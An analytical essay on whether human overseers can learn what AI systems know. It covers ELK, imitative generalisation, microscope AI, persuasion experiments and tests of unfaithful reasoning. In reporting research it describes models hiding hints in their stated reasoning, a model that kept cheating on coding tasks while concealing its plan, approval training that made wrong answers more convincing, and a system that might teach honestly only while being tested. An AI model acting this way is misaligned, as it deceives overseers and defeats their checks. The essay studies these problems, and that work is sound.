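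A better comparison may soon be possible. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, other mathematicians released a 900-page draft proof of the same theorem, which Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. He had worked on it for almost 12 years and says it is not ready for publication. If it holds up, we could see whether experts absorb the human proof or the machine proof faster. Masullo can answer questions about his reasons for every step, though readers can also question Claude.

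### More proofs than readers

The Riemann proof had hundreds of eager readers. If an expert needs 40 hours to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which is probably optimistic, reading them all once would take 28,880 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. If a mathematician would have needed 4,000 hours to find each result, understanding it would take a hundredth as long as discovering it, and the strong claim would be true of every manuscript.

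Fourteen years of work is not much for the whole profession, since a hundred readers could finish it in about seven weeks. But most mathematicians can't read most of the manuscripts, because some areas have fewer than a dozen active researchers. Suppose 30 manuscripts fall in an area with ten qualified people, each of whom can spare 200 hours a year. If they divide the manuscripts between them, they finish in about seven months, but each person understands only three. Understanding all 30 would take each of them 1,200 hours, or six years of spare time. If a similar batch arrives every year, they fall another five years behind each year.

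Better explanations would help such a small group only to a limited extent because, as with the potter's chart, an explanation is worth the work only if enough people learn from it. An account of a manuscript that takes 400 hours to write and cuts each reader's time from 40 hours to four saves time overall only if at least twelve people read it. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding major AI results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. AI systems can also draft the accounts, as they did for the Riemann proof, but someone still has to check that a draft explains the proof correctly, which Lean can't do.

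In practice, mathematicians read the results they find interesting and skip the rest. They can do this because leaving a proof about an obscure problem unread does no harm. An overseer who has to approve an AI system's work has less freedom to skip parts, because a serious flaw could be in a part that seems uninteresting.

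## Proposals for teaching overseers what a model knows

An overseer can read every step of an AI system's plan and still be unable to tell whether it would work. Yudkowsky (2015) illustrates this in *Cognitive uncontainability* with people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running it or explaining how it worked, they wouldn't recognise it as a good solution.

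*Strong uncontainability* points out that even somebody who happened to imagine the exact blueprint of an air conditioner wouldn't expect it to cool a house until she learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. The blueprint shows pipes and a motor, but not what happens inside them. The machine compresses a vapour, which makes it hot, and lets it lose that heat outdoors until it turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a pipe at low pressure, where it evaporates and takes up heat from the room.

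One could reply that the sender should include the physics. The example even supports this, because people in the eleventh century had the same kind of brain as people today, and pupils now learn at school how a refrigerator works.

But the reply depends on the sender noticing which facts the readers lack. In the 1970s, people with working lasers didn't realise that others needed to know about the length of a wire. The readers also need something to build on. They have felt wet skin cool in the wind, and they could feel a pump grow warm as it squeezes air, so they could understand evaporation and compression. Electricity would be much harder for them to understand, though a sender who realised this could replace the motor with a water wheel.

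If the readers can't test the physics, they have to trust the textbook just as they would have had to trust the blueprint. Here they could test part of the physics with the pump, and they could eventually build the machine and see whether it cooled the room. An overseer often can't do the equivalent, because a plan may take years to show results or may cause irreversible harm.

The reply also assumes that the sender has the physics in a form that people can learn. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence could use something that nobody could explain to us, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. A more ordinary possibility is that developers train a network only to predict, and it may predict very well without containing anything in a form that people can learn.

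### The exchange in the ELK report

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches for actions whose predicted footage people like. Some of these actions might put a screen in front of the camera while a robber takes the diamond. The predictor must represent the screen somehow to predict that footage, so the information people need is somewhere inside it.

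To get at this information, the developers could train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. A reporter could answer all of these correctly either by translating what the predictor has worked out or by calculating what a person watching the footage would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the footage would fool people, which is when the developers need the reporter.

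Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method fails. In one proposal, AI assistants help people learn more about the world so that they can label harder cases. For example, the predictor may have learned a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera system's memory under conditions that look harmless. If the assistants helped people discover this fact through ordinary science, people could recognise the attack and train the reporter to report it. The breaker accepts, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do this as well as they can. The assistants would then do most of the discovery and explanation, and people would only have to learn what the assistants explained.

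The breaker answers that training such assistants might take far more computation than training the predictor. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. Science works differently, and there is no particular reason to expect both to find the same knowledge with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold with a model that could break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They think it very plausible that the second model would take significantly more computation to train. They want a method that needs only a little more computation than training an unsafe system, because if it needs much more, somebody may build the unsafe system anyway.

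This objection applies even if overseers learn quickly. Suppose that training the predictor costs $100 million, training a model that can explain the same knowledge costs $2 billion, and an overseer then spends one week, at a cost of $5,000, learning from the explanation. In this case, discovery costs 20,000 times as much as learning, so the strong claim is true. The proposal still fails because the explanation costs too much to produce.

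These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. AlphaFold is consistent with the breaker's objection so far, since biologists use its predictions without having gained new intuitions from it. But Christiano and colleagues admit that somebody might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Such an argument would undermine the objection.

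The builder next proposes imitative generalisation, which applies gradient descent to people's understanding. A computer would search through changes people could make to their picture of the world and pick the one that lets them predict the footage best. Ideally, people would learn about transistors without changing their ideas of diamonds and robbers.

The breaker replies that the best picture of the world for making predictions may not include diamonds or robbers at all. People could then follow its rules and predict every frame of the video, but they couldn't say whether the diamond was in the room, because they wouldn't recognise anything in the rules as a diamond. They would be in much the same position as someone who carries out every step of a language model with pencil and paper. The new picture might also keep the word "diamond" but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody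 noticed.

Some mismatches of this kind would be fairly easy to resolve. If people think in terms of solid objects and the AI thinks in terms of atoms, people can work out how atoms make up objects. A harder case is an AI that predicts society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose workings people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all. They also think AI systems might plausibly think mostly in familiar concepts, but say they don't know enough to be confident either way. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem gives some grounds for hope about concepts like temperature, but it doesn't show where in the AI to find them.

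The builder still has one advantage because people can examine the finished model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe giving us its computer code, enough computing power to run it, and a way to watch ourselves on video. Working out the code might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to tables and people. Once they found the right correspondence, it might be obvious, and their understanding might "click into place". Perhaps this would take "a mere few years".

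If discovery takes 20,000 years and this process takes four, the ratio is 5,000. That is about the strongest version of the strong claim anyone has made about AI, although it is a guess about an imaginary case.

Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with the suggestion either. They want to describe how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any model they might receive, and "maybe it would be obvious" doesn't do that. They don't expect anyone to have time to carry out the whole procedure, but they need a precise description because they would use it to define what the reporter should learn. Without one, the builder still has a model that predicts well and a reporter whose answers may only match what people would believe anyway. ARC offered prizes for new proposals in early 2022 and received 197, but none solved the problem.

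### Choosing explanations by how well people predict with them

Christiano described the idea behind imitative generalisation in 2020, and Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, later illustrated it with photographs of dogs. A network learns to name breeds from labelled photos in which all the huskies happen to be on snow, then has to label new photos in which some huskies are on grass. The network may have learned that a dog is a husky if the bottom half of the photo is white. More training on the labelled photos won't correct this rule, because it fits them as well as the correct one does, but people would find it absurd even if they had never seen a husky.

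Imitative generalisation uses people's judgement to choose between such rules. A computer searches for a text, z, that tells people how to recognise the breeds. It picks the z with the highest score:

score of z = log(how plausible people find z) + sum over the labelled photos of log(probability that people using z give to the correct label)

Barnes gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how the two terms work against each other. Suppose people think there is one chance in 1,000 that "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" is the right description, and one in a billion that "a husky is any dog on a white background" is. People who use the first description sometimes mistake another wolf-like dog for a husky, so they give the correct label a probability of 90 per cent on average. White backgrounds are easy to see, so people who use the second reach 99 per cent. With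 logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

| Text z | Plausibility | Predictions, 50 photos | Total, 50 photos | Total, 500 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −3 | −2.3 | −5.3 | −25.9 |
| White background | −9 | −0.2 | −9.2 | −11.2 |

The sensible description wins with 50 photos, but the absurd one wins beyond about 145. In Barnes's own example the two rules predict equally well, so people's sense of what is plausible decides between them regardless of the number of photos. A text could also be plausible and predict well if it described the dog and added that the huskies in these photos happen to be on snow. People could then use the snow to label the old photos and know to ignore it in the new ones. The method works only if the search finds a text like that.

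Once the computer has chosen z, people use it to label a random sample of the new photos. A second network learns to imitate their labeling and labels the rest. This network doesn't have to extend a rule that worked on snow to grass, because people have already done so.

People couldn't read and score every text in such a search, so Barnes suggests training one model to predict how plausible people would find a text, and another to predict how they would label a photo if they believed the text. People would keep correcting both models as the search moved on to new kinds of text. They would mostly judge which of two texts was more plausible, because people find it difficult to state probabilities.

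If one network were trained both to make predictions and to write explanations, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious, nothing would connect an explanation with the way the network reached its prediction. It could base its prediction on the snow and still write a convincing paragraph about wolf-like dogs. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions themselves, using only z and what they already know. If z leaves out something important, they predict badly and z gets a low score. This is similar to a transfer test, except that the photos used for scoring are the ones the search is trying to fit. A text that listed the right label for every photo would lead to perfect predictions, and only its low plausibility would count against it.

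The method mainly reduces the human labour needed for explanation. A single computer search handles both discovery and explanation, and the result is already in a form people can use. People still have to learn z, and a text they can't learn in the time available will get a low score.

### Whether people can judge a very large explanation

Some alignment researchers doubt that people's sense of plausibility is good enough for this. People are bad at judging how likely even simple statements about the world are, which is one reason they need science. Barnes replies that there is nothing better to use. If people decided, with AI's help, that a network's starting assumptions were better than their own, they could adopt them. She adds that science also has to start from some view of what is plausible, because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations. I think Barnes is right that people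 can't avoid relying on such judgements, but that doesn't make the judgements more accurate.

The size of z is a more serious difficulty. The final network imitates people who are using z, so it can match a network trained directly on the data only if z contains nearly everything useful that such a network would learn. For a task like predicting how a society or a cell will behave, z could be long enough to fill a library.

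To answer one question from a library, people might need only twenty pages, which an AI assistant could find. But to judge how plausible the library is, they have to consider all of it at once, because claims that are each believable may contradict one another. A library of 10,000 pages has about 50 million pairs of pages, and checking each pair for one minute would take more than 400 years of full-time work. Some contradictions appear only when someone compares three or more pages. Barnes suggests that people would only need to say whether a change made the library more or less plausible, but she is unsure how much that would help.

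Words may also be the wrong medium. People probably learn to recognise a breed more easily from pictures than from a description. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photos with only a written guide. The guide would have to explain how to find edges by doing arithmetic on each pixel, and it would be enormously long.

Her alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes attached. One note might label neuron 327 as responding to dogs' ears. The blind person could run the network, read that it had detected pointed ears and a fluffy coat, and conclude that the dog was a husky, without needing to know how the network detects ears. The computer would have to search for the notes and the network together.

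But the notes can be wrong. If a note describes the part that detects snow as a husky detector, people who rely on it will label the original photos just as well. To catch the mistake, they have to notice that the supposed husky detector responds strongly to white ground and hardly at all to ears or tails. They can do this because they already know what a dog is, but they wouldn't know which connections were suspicious for a concept they don't have. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, suspected in 2022 that z would probably consist of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People would then have to understand the inside of a network after all.

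### Using a model as a microscope

Chris Olah, who wrote *Research Debt* with Carter, had already proposed doing that deliberately. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described the proposal in 2019 under the name "microscope AI". Developers would train a network to make predictions but never let it act or give advice. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the parts of a network do, to study what it had learned. People would then use this knowledge to make their own decisions. For example, researchers might train a network to predict which alloys will crack, find the property of the metal that it relies on, and teach engineers to look for that property.

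This approach is attractive for safety because people no longer depend on the network's answers. The network can't carry out a harmful plan if nobody lets it act, and the engineers can test the supposed property of the metal as they would any other hypothesis. But people have to make every decision, which is too slow for some uses, so other developers would still have a reason to let their systems act.

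Microscope AI spares people the work of discovery, which is done in training the network, but adds to the work of explanation. Developers train the network without regard to whether anyone could understand it, so researchers have to translate what it has learned afterwards. Imitative generalisation instead searches directly among things that people can understand. Both proposals assume that whatever a network has learned can be put in a form that people can understand, and nobody has shown this in general.

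There is some evidence that teaching people what a model knows works on a small scale. A team at OpenAI built a collection of images showing what each important neuron in several image-recognition networks responds to. According to Barnes, the team learned a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart by looking at these images. This is an anecdote, and dog breeders could have taught them the same things faster. The chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero are a better example, because the grandmasters had nobody else to learn them from.

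In Hubinger's account, Olah thought that weak networks use confused concepts, which become clearer as networks approach human ability and increasingly alien beyond it. If he is right, success with today's tools could make microscope AI look easier than it will be for superhuman systems, where overseers will need it most.

### Models that teach in conversation

Interpretability researchers usually study a network by taking it apart. In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues argued that a language model can also help people understand it. In agentic interpretability, as they call it, a person and a model converse over many turns. The model infers what the person knows and adapts its explanations to fit, and the person gradually comes to understand the model better. Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher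 who judges her success by what the student comes to understand.

A chess program that could do this might have detected that a grandmaster kept rejecting a sacrifice because she overvalued the lost material, and shown her more positions in which the material didn't matter. Tailoring the teaching in this way mainly reduces the effort of learning. The model also takes over the explaining that people would otherwise do, and it can write a new explanation for each person. That would suit a concept that only a dozen overseers need.

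Kim and colleagues argued for the research but did not report an experiment in which people learned a new concept this way. The existing evidence is mixed. Good AI tutors can teach familiar physics well, but the models that estimated the difficulty of exam questions were poor at judging what students find hard, a skill a teacher needs when she builds up a picture of her student.

The method is also hard to evaluate because each person's questions change the explanation they get, so researchers can't give everyone the same text and compare the results. They could still randomly assign people to talk to the model or study its finished work for the same amount of time, then have everyone solve new cases without help.

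Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may give a less complete picture of a model than taking it apart, and that this makes the approach less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive. A model that has learned what its student finds convincing could use that to mislead her. They suggest, among other things, that researchers change a model's internal workings while talking to it and see whether its account of itself changes as expected. This would give researchers a check that doesn't rely only on the model's answers.

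### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. They propose inventing new words for human concepts that people want to teach to a machine, or for machine concepts that people need to learn.

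One proposal is to add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. Researchers create a list for the new word and train only that list, using examples of the behaviour the word should stand for. In a small model with four billion adjustable numbers, this means adjusting only a few thousand. Users can then use the word to ask for that behaviour. In the first tests, one new word let users control the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

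In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues extended the method to concepts such as flattery and deliberately incorrect answers. They also asked the model to define its new words in ordinary language. This is a step towards explanation, because the training had given the model only examples, not definitions. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model's definition was answers that were not complete, coherent or meaningful. This is related to the word's actual meaning but misses the main point, since a wrong answer can be coherent.

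The researchers checked such descriptions by substituting each one for the new word in a request and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions that people would find useless passed. For example, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on very short answers. Asking for a "lack" answer did make answers shorter, although no English speaker would use the word that way. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

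A new word, like a technical term between experts, saves more effort in later explanations than in learning the concept. An overseer still has to learn what the word means first, from examples or a description. These experiments also used concepts that people already had. The researchers knew what flattery was before they trained a word for it, so they could tell whether the word worked.

If only the model has a concept, nobody can compare the model's description of it with the right answer. The researchers could still run their test, but a machine-only synonym would pass it. They would have to give the description to people and see whether those people could then recognise new cases that the model recognises.

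## Explanations that convince without teaching

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is quicker than testing them on new cases, but their answers are weak evidence. The Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot learned less than the others and didn't notice. Psychologists have found several reasons why people misjudge what they understand.

### Overestimating one's own understanding

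In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies.

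People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. One likely reason is that they confuse being able to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" She wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works, but once she has pressed it she may feel she knows both.

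Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not how well they could explain everyday devices. An overseer will often judge work in the field she trained in. Access to an AI system could make the illusion worse, because people tend to count what they can easily look up as something they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that these illusions will increase as such access gets easier.

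Asking people to explain an idea back, a common remedy, seems to make them more modest about their understanding in general, whereas the usual view is that it reveals gaps in what they know about that idea. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices people hadn't been asked to explain. People may simply give lower ratings the second time, so two further experiments included a group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything, and the effect remained. Trying to explain how a zip works even lowered people's ratings of how well they understood snow. This general modesty is useful, but an overseer who has it still doesn't know which part of the explanation she has misunderstood.

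### Why an answer seems obvious afterwards

People who already know the answer also find it hard to judge how much an explanation has added. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in a 1975 paper, reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a 150-word account of a little-known event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. The others also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each group was told a different outcome, and only one was real, so three-quarters of these groups read a false report.

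Students who read no result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Students who read the false report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who read no result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and outcomes, and in every one the students who read that an outcome had happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported result also affected which facts in the account students thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution from their defeats, and those who read of a Gurkha victory thought it much less relevant.

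People can reasonably change their estimates after learning the result, because it is evidence of how strong the two sides were. Fischhoff's second experiment tested whether people know they have done so. He asked students who had read a result to answer as they would have without reading it, and they overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists a successful one in 2021, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people who have seen the results of scientific experiments also find them more predictable. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records one replication of that study, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. Half a century of other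 research has found hindsight bias in many settings, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it.

Hindsight bias distorts estimates of how hard a concept is to discover and how long it takes to learn. A student who has just read why ammonia is polar may feel that she could have worked it out herself, so she underestimates how hard it was to discover. She may also feel that she has learned the concept before she can apply it to water, so she underestimates how long learning takes. Because both estimates are too low, she could overestimate or underestimate how much harder discovery is than learning.

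### Agreement without accuracy

An AI's explanations can make people more willing to agree with it without making them better at telling when it is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People accepted the AI's recommendations more often when it explained them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

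Training a model to win people's approval can have the same effect. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model this way to answer questions about long passages, then gave people a few minutes to judge its answers. The training made the answers no more accurate, but people mistook wrong answers for right ones 24 percentage points more often. It had evidently made the model's arguments more convincing whether or not its answers were right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people were more confident in a model's answer when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't come with more accurate answers.

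The largest recent experiments concern persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, someone rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for the AI.

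The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can send. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

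People also couldn't tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. An overseer's report that she learned a lot from talking with a system is therefore very little evidence that what she learned is true. These findings are correlational, since nobody randomly assigned people to hear more falsehoods.

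These experiments measured agreement and giving, so they don't show whether anyone learned anything. Some people may have learned a lot, since many of the claims were true and people can be right to change their minds when they hear good evidence. To find out, the researchers would have had to test whether people could use what they had heard, for example to spot a mistake in a new argument about the same policy. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, and one instructed to teach might behave quite differently. When they contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

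One part of the study tested whether people could learn from a machine. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours with a tool that showed them how the researchers had prompted the AI, how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. They could see what the AI did, and the idea of giving people more facts is easy to grasp, but they couldn't type fast enough to use it.

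Limiting the length and speed of a system's explanations might give an overseer more time to think of objections. But when the researchers imposed these limits on the AI, people's ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points out of 100, and nobody knows how much of that drop was a loss of real learning.

### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

A true explanation may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report the reasons the system actually relied on for its answer. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers can test whether it is faithful by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and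 wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated this kind of test in 2025 with models trained much more in reasoning. They asked the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The rates were lower on harder questions, where an overseer would most need the reasoning. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

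Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested more complicated hints and found that when a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. An overseer may therefore learn more from the reasoning behind a long calculation than from the reasoning behind a quick judgement. Training can remove this advantage. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat on programming tasks, and it kept cheating without mentioning the plan. All these models are more than a year old, and the rates may differ for their successors.

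An unfaithful explanation can still teach a true concept. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The network hadn't used that method, but a child who read the description would learn a good way to add. She would probably learn less from the faithful explanation, because she can't easily estimate a total the way the network does.

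Unlike a student, an overseer who has to decide where to trust a system needs to know its actual reasons, because she has to predict what it will do in new conditions. Suppose a model diagnoses patients from their records, and its explanations connect symptoms to diseases as a good textbook would. Medical students could learn from these explanations even if the model actually relies on a note giving the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis. But an overseer who reads them concludes that the model can diagnose from symptoms, and approves it for a clinic where patients arrive without such a note. The model does badly there, although every sentence she read was true.

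### Checking that nothing is missing

An explanation can also be true and faithful but leave out something important. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, much of it about how people would evaluate the work. A commenter on the essay described looking up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they release. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. He suspected that the lower figure came from measuring how long a chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells and assuming that a cell had reabsorbed it, when it may mostly have drifted away. Repeating both measurements would give the same numbers, so somebody would have to notice the assumption to find the mistake.

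If an AI system points out an assumption like this, a researcher can usually check it. But if she asks whether a paper is missing any important idea and the system answers that it looks fine, she has nothing to check. The commenter said this already happens to him when a model praises his work without mentioning a basic confusion in it. This is a worse version of the problem of the 500 empty boxes, because nobody has a list of the ideas that might be missing.

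Carlsmith replied that other sciences have similar difficulties. A company that wants an AI to propose better designs for neural networks can measure whether a proposal works, but it can't tell what better design the AI failed to propose. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve that problem, and alignment researchers could use the solution. He assumed the system isn't deliberately withholding ideas, and agreed the problem would be much harder if it were. In the essay, he adds that the stakes may be lower in other fields, and that the solutions may arrive too late. He also thinks some alignment research is closer to philosophy, with no experiments or proofs to settle a question, and expects it to be harder to evaluate than most science.

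His reply shows that the problem isn't unique to alignment, but it doesn't offer a solution. People accept a colleague's word that nothing is missing partly because they have evidence that she is competent and is really trying. Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI.

One way to test a system that reviews papers is to remove an important idea from good papers and see how often the system notices. Suppose that 30 papers in every 100 are missing something important, and that the system catches 90 per cent of these and never raises a false alarm. It then approves 73 papers, of which three have a gap, or about 4 per cent. But researchers can only remove ideas they already know. If the missing ideas are ones nobody has thought of, and the system catches only half of the gaps, it approves 85 papers, of which 15 have a gap, or about 18 per cent. The test can't show which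 of these figures is closer to the truth.

### Tests that separate teaching from persuasion

A transfer test directly measures whether an explanation has taught people or only persuaded them, because a learner who only agrees with it will do no better on new cases. People should also commit to an answer before they see the right one, since hindsight would otherwise make them think they had known it. Imitative generalisation scores explanations by people's predictions for a related reason. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) similarly recommends that scientists register their predictions before they collect data.

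Neither precaution shows how much of a person's confidence depends on the explanation being true. To measure this, researchers can give some people a false lesson that is as long and as fluent as the real one. Fischhoff's false reports of who had won the war served a similar purpose. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* applies the idea to teaching, using one video that explains the physics correctly and another that contains common misconceptions.

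Suppose an AI system predicts which of a city's water pipes will burst in winter. Its developers say it can teach engineers the main reason, which is that cast-iron pipes break where clay soil meets sand. Researchers randomly divide 300 engineers into three equal groups, and all study the same records of past bursts. The first group also gets the system's lesson. The second gets an equally polished lesson, which the system wrote on request, claiming that pipes burst mainly under busy roads. The third gets only the records. The engineers rate their own understanding and then, without help, predict what happened to 40 other pipes last winter. They then see the system's predictions for 20 more pipes, half of them wrong, and accept or reject each one. All the numbers below are invented.

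| Group | Rating of own understanding (0–100) | Correct predictions | Wrong system predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 45 | 60% | 35% |
| Records and true lesson | 78 | 72% | 55% |
| Records and false lesson | 76 | 51% | 30% |

The true lesson raised the engineers' ratings by 33 points and the false one raised them by 31, so the ratings are almost no help in telling whether a lesson is true. The difference shows up in the engineers' predictions. Engineers with the true lesson got 12 percentage points more of them right than engineers with only the records, so they learned something they could use. If individual scores typically vary by about 12 points, a difference this large between groups of 100 is very unlikely to be chance. Engineers with the false lesson did worse than those with only the records, so they must have trusted the lesson over the records.

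The last column comes closest to measuring an overseer's job. A better score there counts as an improvement only if the engineers didn't also reject more of the system's correct predictions, since rejecting everything would catch every mistake. Even engineers given the true lesson accepted 45 per cent of the wrong predictions. The researchers would also have to tell the third group afterwards that their lesson was false, because otherwise the city's 100 engineers in that group would look for bursts in the wrong places.

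The experiment would still miss several things. The lesson about soil could be true even if the system relies on which pipes the city has repaired before. Researchers could check this by changing the soil type in a pipe's record and seeing whether the prediction changes. The lesson might also leave out a second cause, such as sudden changes in water pressure. That omission might explain some of the engineers' remaining errors, but the test wouldn't show which ones. A system that could recognise the test might teach honestly only while being tested.

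The design also depends on last winter's records, from which the researchers know which predictions were right and which lesson was false. For a plan whose results will take ten years to appear, they would have no such records and might not be able to write a lesson they knew was false.
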